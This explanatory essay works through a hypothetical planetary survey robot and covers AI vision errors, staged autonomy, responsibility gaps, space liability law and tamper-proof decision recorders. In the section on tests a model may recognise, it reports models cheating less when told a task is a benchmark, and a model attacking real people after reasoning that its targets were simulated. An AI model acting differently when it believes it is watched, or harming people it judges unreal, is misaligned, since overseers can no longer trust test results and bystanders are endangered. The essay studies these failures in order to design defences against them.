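The lowest two rows are small, fast models, and a robot's limited power favours small ones. The scores probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, which is less than the best models managed on a single try. Nobody tested whether people would be more consistent than the models over 16 answers.

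Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its score for consistent answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

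In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed. A survey robot could make the same mistake by treating a salt crust as firm ground because the two look alike.

Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer would remove some of the errors, but on average about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Using several models would not reliably help, because they tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The survey robot therefore needs a check that does not depend on interpreting the picture, such as a direct measurement of how far it has sunk.

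### Tests that a model may recognise

Testers also assume that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. This is reasonable for a program that follows fixed rules, but a general AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

A model's suspicion that it is in a test changes the result only if the model would have chosen differently without that suspicion.

Some evidence suggests that it would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a forum user called cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Measurements of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The user objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the choices changed.

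In a small experiment, peralice (2026) measured one such change by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one task, but the difference is large enough to badly mislead a tester who relied on the lower figure.

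The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as simulated, is more worrying for a robot on another world. During a security test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

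Sinking through salt towards alien brine seems far more like an invented scenario than an ordinary drive does, so a model on board might conclude that the brine is not real. Before launch, designers can test whether such a belief would change the model's choices. They can run each trial in several versions, some with hints that it is a test and some without, and reject a model whose choices differ. They could also monitor its written reasoning, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening.

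This is another reason to let the model only suggest routes. A separate program then makes the final choice, so that choice cannot depend directly on whether the model treats the situation as a test. The model could still leave out the best route or describe a bad one misleadingly, so the program should always include staying, reversing and driving on among the options.

### When remaining misalignment is acceptable

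Even after all these tests, the robot may do something people would not want. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that this is true of any autonomous robot. People disagree about who should choose its values and which ones to include, values change, and designers may not manage to express them fully in software. van Lier and colleagues ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than only trying to make alignment as close as possible.

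They compare this with building a playground. Children will sometimes fall, so designers limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground underneath. Parents accept the remaining risk if they can see that it is small and that the designers have taken reasonable precautions. If hotter summers make the slides burn children, people have to reassess equipment they once considered safe.

On this account, the remaining risk has to meet three conditions:

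- It is limited, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is, who is exposed, and whether anyone can reverse it.
- It is justified to the people affected, including those who bear the risk without having chosen it.
- The assessment can be modified when new risks appear.

The first condition is demanding for the survey robot. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability does not by itself make an irreversible harm acceptable, and contaminating a living world would be irreversible. But COSPAR accepts such a harm if its probability is low enough. The agency can satisfy both positions only if it can also show that it has taken reasonable precautions, such as cleaning the robot more thoroughly than the limit requires or keeping it away from ground that might cover liquid.

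The risk is hard to justify because any native organisms would bear it and cannot agree to it. Scientists in other countries, who could lose the chance to study an untouched world, can at least object before launch. Their approval would not be enough, since van Lier and colleagues distinguish between a risk that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable. But publishing the risk estimates and the reasons for the launch would let critics look for mistakes while the agency can still correct them.

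Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots gradually so that the assessment stays open to change. Developers first test what a robot can do, and experts then decide where it may be used. The robot works under several levels of supervision in an organisation such as a museum or hospital before anyone uses one at home. At every stage, people must be able to intervene and shut the robot down or return it to a safe state.

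This advice was written for robots that keep learning and live among people, and it only partly fits a distant survey robot. Nobody can bring the robot back for repairs. A shutdown command might arrive after the wheels were in the brine, and shutting down on a melting crust would be unsafe anyway. The agency can change the software and the rules after launch, but it cannot clean the robot again or remove microbes from the brine.

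The agency can still widen the robot's freedom gradually for routine driving, where people can review one day's decisions before allowing more the next. This doesn't work for emergencies, because the robot might break through a crust on its first drive and so must be allowed to escape by itself from the day it lands. The agency therefore needs its strongest evidence for the escape program before launch, even though the robot may never use it.

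### A staged plan for the survey robot

The survey robot's freedom in routine work can grow in three stages. The thresholds below are invented, like the other numbers in the case.

| Stage | What the robot may do | Evidence needed first | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow routes from Earth, at hours when the ground team could answer in time; record its own choices without acting on them | A proof of the choice rule, and 300 hidden trials without breaking the ranking | A fault in any part the robot needs to escape |
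| 2 | Choose its own timetable and its path between approved waypoints, at the same hours | 300 recorded choices on the new world without breaking the ranking | One choice that breaks the ranking |
| 3 | Do the same at any hour, on kinds of ground it has already crossed | 300 stops at which it sank no more than 5 mm beyond the prediction | Three checks in a row showing more sinking than that |

The permitted hours in stages 1 and 2 are based on the reply time. For a hazard as slow as the salt crust, the ground team can answer in time if the trouble begins between 3 h 20 min before a contact window opens and 1 h 20 min after. The robot should finish driving half an hour before this period ends and use that time to check whether the ground where it parked is holding. If it were sinking at 2 cm an hour, it would drop 1 cm in that half hour, enough to detect while the team can still answer in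 time. A faster hazard could still force the robot to act before a reply arrives.

In stage 1, the robot works out what it would do, and the ground team compares this with what people chose. When the two differ, the robot may have noticed something that people missed. The team should count a choice as a failure if it breaks the ranking or a fixed limit, and investigate the other differences. At ten choices a day, the robot will have made 300 in a month. If none of them fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. That is tolerable in stage 2 because the team can correct most routine mistakes. Stage 3 removes that protection, so it needs evidence about the terrain as well as the choices.

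At every stage, the robot must ask before entering a new kind of ground, because that decision can wait for a contact window.

Only the ground team can move the robot to a higher stage, but the robot returns to stage 1 by itself when a stage ends. Permission for stages 2 and 3 also expires after 30 days unless the team renews it. If the link fails permanently, the robot finishes any routes it has received and then parks. It loses the rest of the survey, which is last on its list of things to protect. Any change to the decision software sends the robot back to stage 1, because its earlier record was made with different software.

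The robot keeps its permission to escape under all of these rules. If its freedom expires while it is sinking, it must still be able to move, so the escape program has to work at every stage. Engineers should also test the program at the moment when one stage changes to another. After landing, the robot can rehearse reversing in short steps on firm ground, which tests the wheels and the measurement of sinking but not how salt behaves.

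In the survey robot case, the crust gives way 12 hours before the window opens, so the robot must already be in stage 3. Its software had misclassified the salt as a type of firm ground the robot had crossed before. Three checks show that the robot is sinking more than predicted. This ends stage 3, and the robot starts to reverse under its permission to escape. If it reaches stable ground, it parks there until the ground team sends a route.

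## Keep a record and settle who answers for the outcome

When the contact window opens, the ground team will learn that the survey robot left the salt without asking anyone. The robot is safe, so nobody has much to answer for. But if the crust had broken and microbes from the robot had entered the brine, people would ask who was responsible, and no person had decided that the robot should reverse.

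### Matthias's two Mars vehicles

The modern debate about such cases began with Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which describes two imaginary vehicles on Mars. A technician on Earth drives the first by remote control. A sandstorm blocks the view, signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias holds that the technician had too little control to be responsible and that nobody else is responsible either, so society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

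The other vehicle steers itself and learns. After crossing some ground, it stores a picture of it and an estimate of how hard it was to cross. When it reaches ground that looks similar, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. It too falls into a hole, but no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the method was appropriate, that the code was correct, and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gained on Mars.

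Matthias's argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has this control as long as the machine works as its manual describes. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither operator nor manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
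4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be fairly responsible for them.

Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap and expects it to widen because society will not give up such machines. Planetary exploration is one of the tasks said to need them.

The survey robot resembles the learning vehicle, since it drove onto the salt after mistaking it for a kind of firm ground it had crossed before. Distance further reduces human control. Matthias notes that when a machine works out of its creator's sight, the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. But people wrote the robot's ranking and its rule for choosing, and the robot cannot change either.

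The weakest step in the argument is the one from prediction to control. Nobody could predict that the robot would misjudge this particular crust, but its designers knew that robots sometimes mistake soft ground for firm. Matthias anticipates this point and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it does not settle who is responsible for one. That is a fair defence of a technician who is steering, but it does not excuse a space agency deciding whether to launch, because the agency's job is to judge that kind of risk and it can decide not to launch.

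### Tracing responsibility to the people who sent the robot

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, traces responsibility to everyone who took part in delegating the task, including those who designed, approved and deployed the machine, even though they later lost knowledge and control. Porter separates responsibility for a harm from blame, which the delegators deserve if they were negligent, if they ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or if their purpose did not justify imposing the risk.

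On this view, the agency, the designers and the members of the ground team who moved the robot to stage 3 would all be responsible for contaminating the brine. They would deserve blame if, for example, they had skipped the hidden trials. If they had run all the tests and the map was worth the remaining risk, they would still be responsible but would not deserve blame.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard similarly argue that people who deploy a machine knowing it may go wrong take a moral gamble and must answer for the result. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that travellers know they might meet a mugger but are not responsible if one attacks them. The comparison does not fit the survey robot well, because travellers risk their own safety and a criminal does the harm. The agency endangers a world that matters to other people, and no other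 person acts between its decision and the harm.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose instead that users lend a machine their own right to act. On this view, people may act freely in society only if they respect the same freedom in others and accept blame when they don't. A machine cannot accept blame, so it has no such right of its own, and its user, here the space agency, answers for what it does. The agency would clearly be responsible if the robot damaged another country's equipment. Its responsibility for the brine is less clear, because microbes have no rights under the theory and the agency would owe a duty only to people who care about them.

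### Accepting responsibility in advance, or sharing it

Somebody could also agree before launch to answer for whatever the robot does. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person in high office should accept this as part of the job. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call it scapegoating, because victims may be compensated but someone who did nothing wrong still takes the blame. That criticism is less fair if the person is the head of the agency, who could have stopped the launch, than if it is an operator on the night shift, who could not.

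*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take on responsibility for such harm simply by declaring that they accept it. Like a promise, a signed declaration can create a duty to explain and to pay. But it cannot give the signer control over what the robot did, so it is a poor basis for blame. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* points out that anyone who fills a responsibility gap with a new law admits that the gap existed. An agency can accept that admission if it fills the gap before launch.

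Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies that there is a responsibility gap and argues instead that too many people are responsible. Kiener starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he walked away and called the death nothing but bad luck. The parents can demand an explanation and an assurance that he took care. According to Kiener, people are answerable in this way whenever they cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they did everything right.

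Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not a proof. David Shoemaker, whose view is closer to the usual one, holds that people answer only for what reflects their own judgement, which would excuse the driver. Kiener replies that the driver had earlier chances to guard against accidents, such as checking the brakes. The survey robot's designers likewise had years to guard against accidents.

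However, if everyone is responsible, perhaps nobody will answer for the outcome. Kiener responds that adding another responsible person does not reduce anyone else's share, and that people who contributed more may have to answer first. This is correct in principle but easy to evade in practice, so before launch the agency should name the office that will answer first. It should name an office rather than a person because a journey to Saturn takes years, and the person who signed may have left by then.

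*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) connects these duties to stages of oversight. People set an AI system's goals and limits, let it act, then inspect what it did and revise the instructions. Who answers for a bad outcome depends on which stage went wrong. The examples in the table apply this scheme to the survey robot.

| What failed | Example | Who answers |
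|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Nobody made salt flats a keep-out zone | The agency |
| Putting the instructions into software | A programmer entered the ranking in reverse | The software's developer |
| Following the instructions | The robot drove on although its rule favoured reversing | The software's developer |
| Inspection | Earlier records showed slight sinking, but nobody read them | The ground team |
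| Nothing | The crust gave way despite every reasonable precaution | The agency, without blame |

### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers think the gap is too small to worry about. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's summary, Sebastian Köhler compares autonomous machines to trained dogs and treats the hard cases as accidents, while Peter Königs doubts that gaps clearly occur or that they matter morally. They would have a good case if the survey robot had sunk into lifeless brine, because the agency would have lost its own property through bad luck, much like the owner of Matthias's remote-controlled vehicle.

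The destruction of the only life on another world is harder to dismiss as an accident. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can assign under our theories and the amount that would satisfy our strong intuitions. A larger loss makes us feel that someone should bear more responsibility, but it doesn't make anyone more at fault. This may be why the same mistake seems to leave a gap when the loss is large but not when it is small.

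*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) notes that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap: in blame, in explanations to the people affected, in accountability to the public, and in the duty to prevent future harm. This distinction is the most useful of the replies for the survey robot. Even if nobody deserves blame, the agency can explain what happened, report to the public and make a repeat less likely. Only the gap in blame would remain, as it should if everyone took proper care.

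Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further. They call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and consider gaps in control the real problem. In an earlier paper, they argued that a control gap arises when a machine does not keep its risks tolerable. The survey robot had such a gap as soon as the crust gave way, because all three options exceeded the contamination limit. The agency should study how to prevent that. But as Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object, an employee who makes fewer mistakes than colleagues still has to answer for the ones they make.

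### Fault and liability in space law

Space law holds states responsible before individuals. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible even for private missions, whereas under general international law a company's acts do not normally count as its state's, as the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) explains. A state therefore cannot easily disclaim responsibility for the survey robot, even if a private company operates it. However, *Space AI* (2025) warns that it is unclear how the treaty applies when an unexpected decision by onboard software contributes to an incident.

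The treaty also requires "continuing supervision" of private missions, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) finds it unclear what this means for long-term exploration. Operators cannot watch every move of a robot that is out of contact for 12 hours, so a reasonable substitute would be to review its records at each contact window and let its permissions expire unless someone renews them.

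A state can owe compensation even if it broke no rule. *Whose Fault Is It?* (2020) explains that responsibility arises from unlawful acts, while liability can follow from lawful ones. The Liability Convention of 1972 sets two standards for liability:

- For damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay whether or not anyone was at fault. If the survey robot's rocket failed and scattered plutonium over another country, careful preparation would be no defence.
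- For damage anywhere else, including on other worlds, the launching state must pay only if it, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault.

In a variation on the case, the robot crushes another state's weather station while reversing. If the ground team had left the station off the map, a person would be at fault. Li (2025) points out in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that if everyone had been careful, the robot's state could argue that an autonomous act breached no standard of care. Li proposes writing such standards for AI systems. An investigator could then ask whether the robot chose as well as a properly designed robot would have with the same information. That test is workable for avoiding a station on a map, but it is much harder to apply to softening salt, because no engineer has shown what a good robot would do there.

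Some of the institute's working group see less need for new law. They would treat an AI failure like any other software fault and rely on product liability. This would cover a programming mistake, but it would offer little if the robot worked as designed and the damage was bad luck. Requiring human control would not always help either, since Bratu, in *Space Liability*, expects that some deep-space missions will be possible only without it.

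The state making the claim also has to prove fault. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026), which deals with orbital debris, describes fault-based liability in space as "nearly inoperative in practice" because establishing who caused the damage is so hard. On a distant world, almost all the evidence would be in the robot's records, and the defending state would hold them.

If the robot contaminated the brine, no one might be able to claim compensation. Only states can claim under the convention, and away from Earth it covers only damage to another state's spacecraft and to people or property on board. No state may own another world, so none could claim for the loss of native life there. A state could still protest that the launching state had broken the treaty's vague ban on harmful contamination. Compensation is therefore available for other people's equipment but not for native life,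 which the robot ranks higher. Because of this gap, the agency should promise before launch to publish the robot's records and answer questions from scientists in other countries.

### What the robot has to record

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites an argument by Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that people can be accountable only if they have knowledge and control at the same time. The survey robot's ground team has control before the robot drives onto the salt, but doesn't have the knowledge until after the robot has left it. A good record comes too late to change this decision, but it gives the team the knowledge it needs to control the next one.

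Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Ingenuity's investigators did not have one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that investigators can find out why the robot chose wrongly.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such a recorder. The recorder can store sensor readings, the commands sent to each motor, the positions the motors reached, and a code and reason for each decision. Every record carries the date, the time and a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents and used to detect changes to them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot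 does. A required field gives the name and contact details of a responsible person.

The draft is meant for robots that work among people, and it would need several changes to suit the survey robot. The decision field is optional in the draft but should be compulsory here. It should also list the options the robot rejected, with the estimates that counted against them. Without this list, an investigator could see that the robot reversed but not whether it had considered driving on.

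The robot has to write down its reasons as it decides, because a model that explains itself afterwards may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. *LLMSat* (2024), a design for a spacecraft run by a language model, requires the craft to justify its decisions to mission control. It would also let the spacecraft rewrite the code of its own subsystems, so the recorder would have to be one the model can't alter.

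Another difficulty is that, under the draft standard, a robot overwrites its oldest records when its memory is full, as aircraft recorders do. Aircraft recorders typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). If the survey robot had 17 hours of memory, then 1 h 40 min before the ground team's command arrived, it would erase its record of the crust giving way. The robot should not overwrite records from around the time of an emergency until the team releases them.

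The draft's checksum would catch accidental damage, such as a fault caused by radiation, but not deliberate changes, because anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum. Since the records may become evidence against the state that holds them, the robot should sign them cryptographically, and the agency should give a copy to an outside body as soon as they arrive.

Nobody could retrieve the robot's recorder from the brine, although investigators can often recover an aircraft's recorder from a wreck. Mounting the recorder and a small radio high on the mast might keep both above the liquid until a contact window opened.

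### The robot's first message

The robot can't send everything to Earth at once, so it should send a short text first and repeat it in case part of it gets lost. At the energy per bit that Dragonfly's designers estimate, a 2,000-character message takes about 800 joules, which a 70-watt generator produces in 11 seconds. A one-megabyte picture takes an hour and a half of the generator's output, so even if the robot used all its power to send pictures, it could send only about five in the 8-hour window.

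In this version of the case, the robot took an hour to reverse 6 metres and has been parked on firm ground for the 11 hours since. Its first message might read:

1. Danger to crews and vehicles: salt crust at the attached coordinates. Looks firm. Parked robot sank 2 cm an hour. Liquid brine about 20 cm below the wheels at detection.
2. Contamination: no sign of contact with brine. Closest distance about 18 cm, estimated. No instrument on board can confirm this.
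3. Condition: all systems working. No sinking for 11 hours.
4. Action: reversed along own tracks in 30 steps of 20 cm, without approval. Estimated time to reach brine: 10 h. Earliest expected reply: 18 h 40 min.
5. Options, with chance of breaking through and chance of contaminating life: stay, 100% and 5%; reverse, 15% and 0.75%; drive on, 40% and 2%. All above contamination limit. Chose the lowest.
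6. Doubts: soil model built for other ground. Map and camera software both classed the crust as firm. Waste heat is the probable cause, not measured.
7. Next: now in stage 1. Will stay parked until a route arrives, unless sinking resumes.
8. Available on request: locked record of the event, wheel data for each step, pictures of the tracks.

The message follows the order of the robot's ranking and separates measurements from guesses, so the ground team does not mistake the robot's explanation for fact. It is also short enough to read in a minute. Baum and colleagues warn that a system fails at inspection if it produces a million justifications that no human can read.

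### What the ground team may change afterwards

The robot is stable, so the ground team no longer has to decide within four hours. If the team wants more data during the same window, it must send its request from Earth before 18 h 40 min on the robot's clock, but it can leave the new route until a later window.

The team should judge the decision by the information the robot had at the time. Engineers can run the recorded readings through a copy of the software on Earth to check that it makes the same choice and find which readings most affected it. They should also look for questions the instructions didn't answer, such as whether the robot should have stopped to photograph the cracked salt before it left.

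The good outcome is only weak evidence that the robot's estimates were right. If the team had thought the chance of failure was equally likely to be 15% or 50%, one safe retreat would raise the probability that it was 15% only to 63%.

The ground team may immediately mark the salt, and any ground that looks like it, as a keep-out zone, because this only restricts the robot. The team may also send a route that avoids the crust. It may correct the soil model and the software that classified the salt as firm only after engineers have repeated the tests. Changes to the ranking or the contamination limit still need the space agency's approval. The team may add comments to the robot's original record but may not edit or delete it, so that a later investigator can check the team's conclusions too.
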